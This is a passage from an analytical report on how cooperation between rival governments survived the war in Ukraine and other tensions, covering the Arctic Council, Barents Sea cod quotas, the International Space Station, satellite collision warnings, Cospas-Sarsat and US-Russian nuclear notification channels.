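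Six Indigenous organisations, including the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Russian Association of Indigenous Peoples of the North, sit with the states as "permanent participants". They may attend every meeting, and the states must consult them fully, according to High North News' *Greenland Science Week*, but only states count towards a consensus. Six working groups of researchers and officials do most of the Council's work. They monitor pollution and climate, study wildlife and the sea, prepare for accidents such as oil spills, and advise on sustainable development.

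The founders kept military matters out of the council, as ArcticToday's *Denmark takes over rotating Arctic Council chairship from Norway* notes. This stopped members from arguing about them in meetings, but could not prevent members from staying away because of a war elsewhere.

### The pause and the partial return

Russia was chairing the Arctic Council when it invaded Ukraine. On 3 March 2022 the other seven member states announced that they would not travel to Russia for meetings and would temporarily stop attending all other council meetings, including those of its working groups, according to the Swedish government's *Joint statement on Arctic Council cooperation following Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2022). They argued that the council's work had always rested on respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity. Western governments were linking Arctic cooperation to a conflict elsewhere,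 since no Arctic dispute had caused the pause. Russia called the decision "regrettable", said that Arctic cooperation should be kept apart from tensions elsewhere, and carried on with its programme at home, as Koivurova describes.

In June 2022 the other seven members resumed limited work on projects in which Russia had no role, according to *Arctic Council to resume work without Russia* (Kubny, 2022). For a time, the Council had no active projects that involved all eight members.

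As in the Antarctic bodies, the consensus rule prevented the other members from suspending Russia, which probably helped keep Russia in the Council. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which gives governments scientific advice on fish stocks, did suspend Russian scientists in March 2022, and Russia withdrew in 2024.

Norway took over the chair in May 2023, at an online meeting of officials that Russia hosted from Salekhard in Siberia. Norway's main goals were to keep all eight members in the council and to restart its work, according to the Norwegian government's *The Arctic Council*. Later that year the eight states agreed that working groups could handle projects by written procedure, and in February 2024 they agreed to let the groups meet online, so Russian experts could take part again. Denmark took the chair in May 2025, at another online meeting, and the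 council announced its first new projects since the invasion.

There were 41 of them. *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig, 2026) nevertheless reports that progress is inconsistent and often slow, and that the ban on meeting in person has greatly hampered the work. The diplomats' meetings are still on hold. Kenneth Høegh, the Greenlander who chairs the senior officials, used to hold separate informal talks with the states, the Indigenous organisations and the working groups. He has since tried a format that brings these groups closer together, according to Arctic Portal's *Arctic Council tests new consultation model to strengthen cooperation amid ongoing challenges*.

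Høegh also has to deal with a dispute among the seven members other than Russia. When Denmark took the chair, the American president was seeking to annex Greenland, whose foreign minister now leads the council.

The Arctic Council turned 30 in September 2026. *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, described its work as largely frozen and its standing as fading. In Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026), Russian foreign ministry official Vladislav Maslennikov blamed the West for this. Sputnik's *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms* (2026) reported that he had also said Russia was not looking for another body to replace the council. Sweden is due to take the chair in May 2027.

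Keeping the dormant council allowed the eight states to approve projects in 2025 without first negotiating a new organisation with Russia. But the council has preserved less than the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation did in the 1950s, because it has lost the regular meetings at which its members' diplomats could agree on a new purpose.

The seven other members stopped attending the Arctic Council partly because Russia held the chair, which made attendance more embarrassing. They also lost little by staying away, since the council issues assessments and recommendations, no rule lapses if it doesn't meet, and Russia was the only member state left. Western governments kept their seats in the Antarctic bodies because an absent government would give up its veto over fishing limits and leave the decisions to Russia, China and others.

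### What the missing Russian stations do to the data

Russia has about half of the Arctic's land and most of the world's permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year). *Russian dilemma for global arctic science* (Rees and Büntgen, 2024) reports that programmes between Russian and Western institutions that were active in January 2022 ended almost immediately after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The eight Arctic states had signed a legally binding agreement on scientific cooperation in 2017, but it did not prevent this, so a treaty basis for the Arctic Council might not have helped much either.

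*Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen et al., 2024) measured part of the damage. It studied INTERACT, the largest network of northern research stations, with 94 stations, 21 of them in Russia. It assessed how well the 60 station locations north of 59 degrees north that its method could use, 17 of them Russian, represented the whole Arctic.

Nobody has measurements from everywhere in the Arctic, so the researchers used eight climate models to estimate conditions across it in 2016–2020. They compared the station locations with the whole region on eight variables, including temperature, snow depth and soil carbon, first with the Russian stations and then without them. For scale, they also calculated how far each variable shifts in the models by 2096–2100 if greenhouse gas emissions stay very high.

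The measure, D, is the largest gap between two distributions. If D is 0.21 for plant biomass, then at some level of biomass, the share of stations below that level differs by 21 percentage points from the share of Arctic land below it. A D of zero means a perfect match. The table gives the averages for four of the eight variables.

| Variable | Bias with all 60 stations | Bias without the 17 Russian stations | Projected change by 2096–2100 |
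|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Precipitation | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Plant biomass | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Soil carbon | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Before the war, the network was already skewed towards warmer and wetter places with less carbon in the soil. Removing the Russian stations increased the skew for every variable. The effect was clearest for plant biomass, because about half of the stations in the northern forest zone were Russian and the Siberian taiga dropped out entirely. Median plant biomass across the Arctic is 0.56 kilograms of carbon per square metre. The median at the stations was 0.35 with the Russian stations included and 0.16 without them.

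The study became known for its comparison with climate change. It describes the increase in bias for precipitation and biomass as similar in size to almost 80 years of projected change, but its figures show this for the total bias, not the increase. The loss of the Russian stations added only 0.08 or 0.09 of that total, and the rest existed before the invasion.

The study also measured where stations stand, not errors in forecasts. Aarhus University's article *The war in Ukraine hits climate science* (2026) suggests that the real climate may already have reached a state that scientists expected only by 2100. A D value cannot support that claim, but it does show that an average of the remaining stations will misrepresent the Arctic as a whole in a predictable direction.

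Research on carbon emissions shows the same pattern. Researchers lost 27 Russian sites in a network that had captured 55 percent of the variability in the landscape, according to bne IntelliNews' *Permafrost thaw accelerating climate change, studies warn*. Schuur, Pallandt and Göckede warn that satellites can only partly replace ground measurements, because they need sunlight, which is scarce in the far north, and depend on models to infer emissions. They propose building more stations outside Russia. A $41 million American project that was to monitor permafrost in Russia has already moved to Canada and Alaska, according to Harvard International Review's *Freezing Relations*.

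The council's pause was not the only cause. The European Union, national governments and universities cut their own links, and INTERACT, which the EU funds, put its Russian stations on hold. Rees and Büntgen had warned that collaboration could not be restarted quickly, and the council's partial return has not restored it. In 2026 Western researchers still could not use the 21 Russian stations, and the Aarhus group was looking for places elsewhere with similar climate and soil to fill the gaps. Only two Russians registered for that year's main Arctic science conference.

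### The Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission

Norway was among the seven states that paused the Arctic Council. It also froze its other institutional cooperation with Russia in 2022, but made an exception for fisheries. The Joint Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Commission, which is based on treaties of 1975 and 1976, sets yearly catch limits for the Barents Sea. Its annual talks have always ended in an agreement.

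The commission's strength comes largely from the cod's life cycle. *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks* (Brown, 2026) explains that young cod grow up in Russian waters and move into Norwegian waters to spawn when they mature. Russian boats want to fish in the Norwegian zone, where the big fish are. Norway wants them there too, because otherwise the boats might catch young cod before the fish can breed. *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet* (Jørgensen, 2026) calls this a "balance of terror". If cooperation collapsed, Russia would expect to lose access to the Norwegian zone and Norway would fear for the stock. The two countries agreed at the start to split cod and haddock equally, so they do not reopen the hardest question, how to divide the catch, each year.

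The arrangement continued through the war, though under strain. Norway banned Russian ships from its ports in 2022 but exempted fishing vessels, which it then limited to three ports. That limit had less effect than it might appear to, because Russian boats already made more than 90 percent of their Norwegian deliveries at those ports. When ICES suspended its Russian members, scientists from the two countries set up their own group within months and kept using ICES methods. As the cod stock shrank, the commission cut the quota by 20 percent in both 2022 and 2023 and by 25 percent in 2024. Only the last cut was smaller than the scientists had advised, by six percentage points.

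The hardest test came in July 2025, when Norway joined EU sanctions against Norebo and Murman Seafood, two Russian companies that the EU linked to spying and sabotage. Together they catch 40 to 50 percent of Russia's Barents Sea cod. The companies lost access to Norwegian ports and could not get new licences for the Norwegian zone. After an emergency meeting in August, Ilya Shestakov, the head of Russia's fisheries agency, said Russia would close its zone to Norwegian boats unless Norway reconsidered within a month.

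The month passed and he took no action. The minutes of the meeting, which the governments released only in December, contain no such deadline, but they record that Russia reserved the right to take countermeasures and to withdraw from the commission's working bodies. On 18 December the two sides agreed on a quota of 285,000 tonnes for 2026, a further cut of 16 percent, although Norway had kept the sanctions.

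In October 2026 the commission met in Istanbul, in person for the first time since 2019. It raised the cod quota for 2027 to 325,000 tonnes, the first increase in six years (Bye, 2026, *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*). The two sides also approved a joint research programme (Sedova, 2026, *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год*). By early December Russia had divided its share among its companies.

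### Why the quota held

Money is one explanation. Brown cites an estimate that the cod fishery is worth nearly $3 billion a year, and the Russian fishing industry urged its government to settle the sanctions dispute by diplomacy. But money alone does not make rivals cooperate, since they can also fight over it. In this case, neither government could damage the other's catch without damaging its own. If Russia had let its boats take the young cod, it would have had fewer adult cod to catch later.

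The form of Norway's sanctions also helped. They applied to only two companies, which could still fish around the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, and the rest of the Russian fleet kept its access to the Norwegian zone. Russia therefore still had a great deal to lose, which gave Norway leverage that it would have given up by expelling every Russian boat. Jørgensen adds that Russia wanted to keep the EU from gaining a say over the Barents Sea, and that its officials presented the 2025 agreement as a defeat for European attempts to split the two neighbours.

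The Barents Sea quota expires each December, and the deadline pushes Norway and Russia to settle because both fleets would feel the lack of an agreement within a season. Expiry dates have worked less well around Antarctica, where they have let single members end fishing rules. Russia probably lost little when it blocked the toothfish limit at South Georgia.

Permafrost research has no annual deadline like the one for setting fishing quotas. If a station in Siberia stops sending data, the harm is spread over the whole world and several decades, so no minister has to answer for it that year. Marine scientists from Norway and Russia kept working together throughout, despite the same sanctions and mistrust, because the quota depends on their estimates. Whether cooperation continued depended less on the kind of science than on whether a government needed the results that year.

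The commission has nevertheless lost some of its functions. According to Jørgensen, Russia used the sanctions dispute to withdraw from working groups that it valued less or that gave Norway too much information. These included the Analysis Group, which combines data from both countries to detect overfishing. Norway exposed heavy Russian overfishing in the early 1990s and suspected it again after 2000. If overfishing resumed, the two governments could keep signing annual agreements based on less reliable catch figures.

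## The International Space Station and other space links between rivals

The United States and Russia depend on each other on the International Space Station because of how engineers divided the work, whereas Norway and Russia depend on each other in the Barents Sea because of where cod spawn. The station's first module was launched in 1998, and people have lived aboard continuously since November 2000. The main operators are NASA, the American space agency, and Roscosmos, Russia's state space corporation. Europe, Japan and Canada are smaller partners.

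### Who supplies what

The station orbits about 400 kilometres up, where there is still enough air to slow it down. Engines have to push it back up regularly, or it would fall to Earth within a year or two. Russian engines have provided most of these boosts, some from Zvezda, the main Russian module, and others from the Progress cargo ships, which also refill Zvezda's fuel tanks. The same engines move the station out of the way of debris.

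The American segment's large solar arrays produce most of the station's electricity, including much of what the Russian segment uses. Its four heavy spinning wheels keep the station pointing the right way without burning fuel. When the wheels reach the limit of the turning force they can absorb, Russian thrusters usually fire so that controllers can reset them.

NASA runs its half of the International Space Station from Houston, and Roscosmos runs the other half from Korolyov, near Moscow. Fifteen governments signed the station's governing agreement in January 1998. It gives each partner jurisdiction over the modules it registers and over its own nationals on board. The United States leads the management of the programme, but it cannot order a repair to a Russian module. The partners also waive most claims against each other for damage. Any partner can leave on one year's written notice,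 so the agreement alone would not keep a government in the programme.

The United States has become less dependent on Russia since then. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, only Russia's Soyuz spacecraft could carry people to the station, and NASA eventually paid about $90 million for a seat. SpaceX's Crew Dragon ended that monopoly in 2020. In June 2022 an American cargo ship, Cygnus, raised the station's orbit, and a cargo version of Dragon did the same in November 2024. The following year another Dragon arrived with extra engines and fuel so it could keep raising the orbit for months. NASA has also hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will push the station into the ocean at the end of its life.

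Visiting spacecraft cannot yet fully replace Russian thrusters, especially for steering, and the American half was not designed to fly alone. Russia has fewer alternatives. A module it added in 2021 has its own solar panels, but Russian cosmonauts have no other station to go to.

### Threats to leave, and an exchange of seats

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Joe Biden said that new sanctions would degrade Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Roscosmos, asked on Twitter who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if the Americans blocked cooperation. NASA replied that the new export controls still allowed civil space cooperation with Russia. The United States had exempted the one link it could not easily do without, as Norway had with its fisheries.

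Rogozin did not act on his threat. On 30 March the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei came home in a Soyuz with two cosmonauts, as planned. President Vladimir Putin dismissed Rogozin on 15 July, and on the same day NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement to exchange seats on their spacecraft. Less than two weeks later Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave the station after 2024, without saying when. In April 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

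Under the exchange, American astronauts fly on Soyuz and Russian cosmonauts fly on Crew Dragon, and neither agency pays the other. The spacecraft that brings a crew up stays docked as its lifeboat. If all the Russians had come on a Soyuz and it had to leave early, nobody trained to run the Russian segment would remain, and the same would be true of the Americans and Dragon. Mixed crews ensure that at least one person trained to run each segment stays aboard. Joshua Finch, a NASA spokesman, gave this reason when he confirmed an extension of the exchange in November 2026, according to Govorit Moskva's *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС*.

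Frank Rubio, the first American to fly under the agreement, soon needed help from both sides. In December 2022, the Soyuz that had brought him and two Russian cosmonauts to the station leaked its coolant. Roscosmos needed about two months to send up an empty replacement. In the meantime, the crew moved Rubio's custom-fitted seat liner into a Dragon so that he could use it in an emergency evacuation. This also lowered the risk for the two cosmonauts, because a Soyuz without cooling would heat up less with two people inside than with three. Rubio came home in the replacement Soyuz after 371 days in space.

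The exchange has usually been short-term. In August 2026 Dana Weigel, who manages the station for NASA, said the agencies normally settled such matters a year to a year and a half ahead, Sputnik reported. The November extension runs to 2030, according to Galkin in *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*.

### A broken launch pad, a missile strike and a leak

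On 27 November 2025 a Soyuz carrying two Russians and an American lifted off safely from Baikonur, Russia's leased cosmodrome in Kazakhstan. A service platform under the rocket had not been properly secured, and it crashed into the trench below the pad. This was the only pad from which Russia could launch crews or cargo to the station, and no spare was ready. Roscosmos had to postpone a Progress flight due in December.

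The failure had little effect on the station. The Dragon with the extra engines was already docked and could raise the station's orbit, and a Russian cosmonaut still flew there in early 2026 on an American spacecraft. American equipment made up for a Russian failure, as Russian Soyuz flights had made up for the lack of the Shuttle. Roscosmos finished its repairs, and Russia launched its next crew from the same site on 14 July 2026.

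Neither partner in the space station can protect its supply line from a third country that has good reason to attack it. In mid-August 2026, Ukraine fired missiles at the plant in Samara that makes Soyuz rockets. These rockets carry people and cargo to the station. They also launch most of Russia's military satellites, which was the reason Ukraine gave for the attack. In *An analysis of Ukraine's missile strike on the Progress rocket factory*, Hendrickx (2026) judges that the strike probably achieved only part of its purpose, and notes that Russia still has only one active pad at Baikonur for its Soyuz-2 rockets. A Soyuz rocket launched another Progress cargo ship on 24 November, according to Kommersant's *Ракета-носитель с грузовым кораблем «Прогресс МС-36» запущена с Байконура* (2026).

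NASA and Roscosmos have disagreed more directly about small cracks in a tunnel at the back of Zvezda, which have leaked air since 2019. The Russians have tended to blame metal fatigue from tiny vibrations, while NASA has suspected several causes acting together. On 5 June 2026, while Russia was trying to fix a crack, the leak doubled from about one pound of air a day to two. NASA ordered five people into a docked Dragon to prepare for evacuation and let them out about two hours later (Reuters, *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station*, 2026). One of the five was a Russian cosmonaut. Roscosmos said there was no immediate threat to the crew.

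NASA could order people to take shelter, but it could not decide how to repair the cracks, because the Zvezda module is Russian. The two agencies kept talking because they depended on each other, but they still disagreed, and had already argued about the repair for months.

The United States and Russia extended their partnership despite the quarrel. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, travelled to Baikonur for the July launch, the first visit by a NASA chief in eight years (Isachenkov, 2026, *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch*). While he was there, the two sides agreed to run the station through 2030 instead of 2028 and to wind it down together (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030*). Isaacman said they had also discussed common technical standards for future stations. In October Dmitry Bakanov, the head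 of Roscosmos, said the station might come down in 2031 or 2032.

The station has done better on the three levels of survival than any other body in this comparison. The agreement is in force, crews work aboard every day, and the partners have handled emergencies together while their governments were in deep dispute. The partnership has had little effect beyond the station. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own old satellites in a weapons test, and the debris forced the crew, including its Russian members, to take shelter.

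### What ended in 2022

Most other space links between Russia and the West broke within weeks of the invasion. The largest was ExoMars, a joint programme of Roscosmos and the European Space Agency (ESA) to look for signs of past life on Mars. Europe had built a rover, and Russia was to provide the rocket and most of the landing craft for a launch in September 2022. ESA suspended the mission in March and ended its cooperation with Roscosmos on the mission in July, then began building a European lander with American help for a launch in 2028.

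| Project | State in February 2022 | Cost of stopping | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | In orbit with a crew | Danger to the crew and loss of the station | Continued |
| ExoMars rover | On the ground, seven months from launch | At least six years' delay for Europe, and a lost mission for Russia | ESA ended the cooperation |
| ExoMars orbiter, with two Russian instruments | Circling Mars since 2016 | Loss of data for both sides | Continued |
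| eROSITA, a German telescope on a Russian satellite | Mapping the sky in X-rays | Loss of data, mostly for scientists | Germany put it into safe mode |
| Soyuz launches from French Guiana | Regular service | Lost income for Russia, and fewer rockets for Europe | Russia withdrew its staff |

Joint projects that are already running can still be stopped. The X-ray telescope was working well when Germany switched it off two days after the invasion, while a second, Russian telescope on the same satellite carried on. Rogozin later said that Russia would restart the German instrument by itself, and Russian scientists objected that this could damage it. Switching it off had been safe, and the German government, at least, lost little by it. By contrast, ESA controls the Mars orbiter and would have gained nothing by turning off the Russian instruments on it.

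Politics cannot explain the difference between ExoMars and the station either, because the same European governments ended cooperation with Russia on one while their astronauts kept living with Russians on the other. When ESA ended the cooperation on the rover, Rogozin responded by telling the cosmonauts on the station to stop using a robotic arm that Europe had supplied. He lost his job three days later. On 21 July the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti and the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev went on a spacewalk together to work on that arm.

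The station kept running and ExoMars did not, mainly because governments had more to lose by leaving the station. Ending ExoMars wasted years of work, but it put nobody in danger and both sides could do without the mission. Leaving the station would have endangered a government's own crew and ended its astronauts' main work. The exemption from sanctions also mattered, because without it NASA could not have lawfully kept dealing with Roscosmos. But the United States wrote the exemption because it needed the station, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

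Mutual dependence may not fully explain why the partnership has lasted, because cooperation grew closer between 2020 and 2026 even as American dependence on Russia fell. Perhaps both agencies want the station for its own sake, or perhaps they still depend on each other enough to keep cooperating. Russia has moved its departure date from "after 2024" to 2028 and then to 2030, which suggests that its threats to leave were more a bargaining tactic than a plan.

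### Collision warnings between the United States and China

China has never taken part in the International Space Station and built its own station, Tiangong. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, added a clause to NASA's budget that Congress has renewed ever since. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending money on any bilateral programme or coordination with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites.

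The ban does not cover meetings and projects involving many countries. NASA may also make an exception if it first certifies to Congress that the activity would not pass on sensitive technology or involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. NASA has used this exception for safety. In early 2021, for instance, it exchanged orbital data with China's space agency so that their spacecraft would not collide around Mars.

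Staff who fear breaking such a law can easily go further than it requires. In 2013 officials at a NASA centre in California barred Chinese nationals from a conference on distant planets. Several American astronomers announced a boycott, Wolf wrote that his clause did not apply to such meetings, and NASA reversed the decision. Wolf's supporters worry that the law is enforced too loosely. In June 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) called for strict enforcement, arguing that China had exploited the agency's work for far too long.

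Satellites still pass near each other, and operators call a close approach a conjunction. In principle, each operator predicts where its satellite will be, and one satellite moves if the chance of a collision is too high. If both move, they may move into each other's new path, so the operators need to agree on which one moves. A two-sentence message is enough for that.

For years, messages about close approaches between satellites went mostly from NASA to China's space agency, which often did not reply. *Opening lines of communications for space safety*, in The Space Review, reports that Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described the contact as "emails and dropboxes" at a congress in Sydney in October 2025, and blamed political and legal reasons. When NASA expected a close approach, it would write that it was going to move its own satellite and ask the Chinese to hold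 theirs still. Once the Chinese satellite moved anyway, though without harm.

Poor communication had already caused one public dispute. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that satellites from SpaceX's Starlink internet service had twice come dangerously close to Tiangong that year, with a crew on board. The station had moved out of the way both times. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites from public data, confirmed the encounters. He calculated that the October pass would have come within one kilometre if the station had not moved, according to another article in The Space Review. The American government answered that the satellites had not come close enough to pose a risk and that China had never contacted it. China's foreign ministry then said that it had sent several emails and received no reply.

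Each government accused the other of ignoring its emails. Both may have been telling the truth, if the messages went to an unmonitored address or to an office with no authority to answer. China had also complained that it could not predict the Starlink satellites' movements. A prompt message about their planned movements would have resolved that complaint, whoever was right about the distance.

On 1 October 2025, China's space agency wrote to NASA first about a possible conjunction. Drew recalled the message as "We recommend you hold still. We'll do the maneuver," and said that his colleagues had celebrated. *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, an article on Space.com, points out that the message also showed that China could now track objects well enough to give such a warning.

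China may have become more interested in safety, or it may have more to lose now that it is launching thousands of satellites. The second reason is more encouraging because it would last. An operator with a few satellites can rely on others to move out of the way, but once both countries have large fleets, neither can avoid the other's satellites without knowing where they are going to move. One message is weak evidence, though. It is still unknown whether China would send such a warning during a crisis over Taiwan, and this exchange took place when neither government was looking for contacts to cut off.

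Companies at the same congress described a more basic problem, which was knowing whom to contact. Josef Koller, a manager at Amazon, estimated that 1,500 working satellites passed through the orbits of his company's network, and that it had contact details for only half of them. When his team rang the operator of a Korean satellite, the person who answered said he had not ordered anything from Amazon, and a colleague who spoke Korean had to sort it out. Peng Zhang, of the Chinese satellite company GalaxySpace, said his firm always knew whom to contact about radio frequencies but not about satellite movements. Governments have long registered their frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, but no comparable list exists of the people who steer the satellites.

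### Cospas-Sarsat and the distress beacon

In 1979, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed with Canada and France to build Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress. The Soviet Union built the Cospas half, and the three Western countries built Sarsat.

A sailor or pilot in trouble sets off a beacon, or a crash sets it off automatically. About every 50 seconds, the beacon sends a burst of roughly half a second on a frequency reserved for distress beacons. The burst's 112 or 144 bits include the beacon's identity, the country that registered it and sometimes its position. A satellite from either side passes the signal to a ground station, which works out the location if the message does not include it. A control centre then forwards the alert to the rescue service responsible for that area.

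Relations were bad throughout the early years. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in 1981, President Ronald Reagan refused to renew the general American-Soviet agreement on cooperation in space, and it lapsed in May 1982. The rescue project still went ahead, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite at the end of June. In September the satellite picked up the signal of a small plane that had crashed in British Columbia, and rescuers reached three survivors. The four governments signed a permanent agreement in 1988, and Russia has remained a party since its invasion of Ukraine. The system has helped save tens of thousands of people.

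Mutual dependence explains less here than it does on the space station. Either side could have run a system by itself, although with half the satellites, people in distress would have waited longer for one to pass overhead. It was probably more important that cooperating required little. Each side built its own satellites and ground stations, and they had to agree only on the signal and how to pass alerts along. Neither learned much about the other's technology, and the format left no room for a political statement. Ending the project would have hurt sailors of every nationality and given neither government any leverage.

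The format also helps with false alarms, which make up the great majority of alerts. They often happen because somebody has knocked a beacon or thrown it away while it still worked. Rescue centres can look up the registered owner and telephone before they send a helicopter, without having to ask a rival government whether the alarm is real.

Distress calls, however, are unusually easy for rivals to share, because the sender wants to be found and a sinking trawler rarely embarrasses a government. When the Soviet submarine K-278 caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989, its commanders relied on their own navy's radio and ships. Norway had rescue aircraft that could have reached the area, but it learned of the accident too late to help, and 42 men died. The Soviet Union had helped found the rescue system ten years earlier, but no government was willing to use an open channel for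 a secret vessel.

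## Military hotlines and nuclear exchanges between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet navy would not use an open channel for K-278, although Moscow had by then shared a private line with Washington for 26 years. The two governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when coded letters between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could take half a day to arrive. Under a memorandum of June 1963, they exchanged teleprinters and linked them by cable, with a radio circuit as backup. The hotline had no telephone, despite its popular image. Written messages gave translators time to work and left each leader with an exact record.

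American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War, and exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it, within reach of a Soviet fleet. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin what the planes were doing. Johnson lost nothing by telling him, because the Soviet ships would have detected the planes anyway. Kosygin could also check the claim against what his navy saw, and both men wanted to stay out of the war.

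### Yearly reviews between two navies

Leaders could not use the hotline for every near miss between destroyers. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naval staffs then negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement in two nine-day sessions. William Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the speed to practical discussions that drew little political attention. The navies' civilian and military heads signed the agreement at a summit in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the summit's big arms control treaties overshadowed it.

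Under the agreement, captains must take steps to avoid collisions, keep out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Ships spying on the other side must stay at a safe distance. Neither navy has to keep away from the other's coast. Officers from both navies meet once a year to review the past year's incidents.

The yearly review of the Incidents at Sea agreement was nearly postponed in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The USS Harlan County had gone to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations in April. The Navy's chief considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, talked officials out of it. He argued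 that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to complain about violations.

The delegation went to Moscow and showed its government's anger by skipping the lavish outings. Its hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When the Soviets came to Washington the following year, their tour included a hardware store in Virginia instead of New York. The talks themselves stayed cordial. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that the Soviets stopped a pattern of harassment when the Americans raised it at a review. He also said that his own pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint.

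An angry government has a reason to stay away from most meetings, but it also has a reason to attend the naval review, where it can get its complaints dealt with. According to the U.S. Navy, delegations from the two navies were still meeting in Moscow in July 2018. The agreement was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Messages that need no permission

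In 1983 Senator Sam Nunn and Senator John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement for the United States before joining the Senate, led a group that proposed centres in both capitals to watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss nuclear doctrine. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). The agreement of 15 September 1987 put one centre in the US State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry, to pass on notices that other agreements required.

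Each notice follows a format the two sides agreed in advance. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, a government that plans to test a long-range ballistic missile must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area. The staff do not need a minister's approval for each message because their government has in effect already authorised it. Staff at each end answer a test message every two hours. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviets in its first year.

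The staff can also send messages that fit no set format. When the United States raised its nuclear alert level on 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who watched for missiles. They took the rocket for a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the system for ordering a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have prevented this. That seems likely, because the centre is in the defence ministry, which needed the information.

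The number of messages sent through the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres does not prove that the centres have made war less likely. They were also not meant for deliberate threats. In 2013 the two governments added notices about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American presidential election. The warning arrived, but the interference was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

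### Which notices outlasted New START

The 2010 New START treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States. Both sides kept sending the notices it required during the first year of the war in Ukraine. The American centre sent 1,182 notices in 2022 and received 891, both more than in 2021. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty and linked its return to an end to American support for Ukraine.

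On 29 March 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia had ended every kind of notice under New START, including those for test launches, according to Interfax's *All forms of New START notifications, including test launch warnings, suspended*. By the next day he had made clear that Russia would still announce missile tests under the 1988 agreement. ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023) reports that he would not say whether this covered every test that New START had covered. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that American officials had expected the launch notices to continue. The United States withheld its own half-yearly data in response to the suspension, according to the Arms Control Association, but kept sending other notices until June in the hope that Russia would return.

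| Exchange | After Russia's suspension in February 2023 | After the treaty expired in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of bases | None | No longer required |
| Half-yearly data on forces | Both sides stopped | No longer required |
| Notices on the location and status of weapons | Russia stopped at once, the United States in June 2023 | No longer required |
| Notices of ballistic missile launches | Continued under the 1988 agreement | Still required by the 1988 agreement |
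| Test and service messages between the centres | Continued | Still part of the 1987 agreement |

Neither government publishes its launch notices, so outsiders cannot easily check whether both have sent all of them since the treaty expired. But in 2023, the separate agreement allowed Putin to punish the United States by suspending New START and still receive warnings of American launches, which Russia needs as much as the United States needs Russia's.

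### The calls China did not take

China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998. In January of that year, their defence ministries signed an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea, according to FAS. Neither arrangement helped much in the crises that followed.

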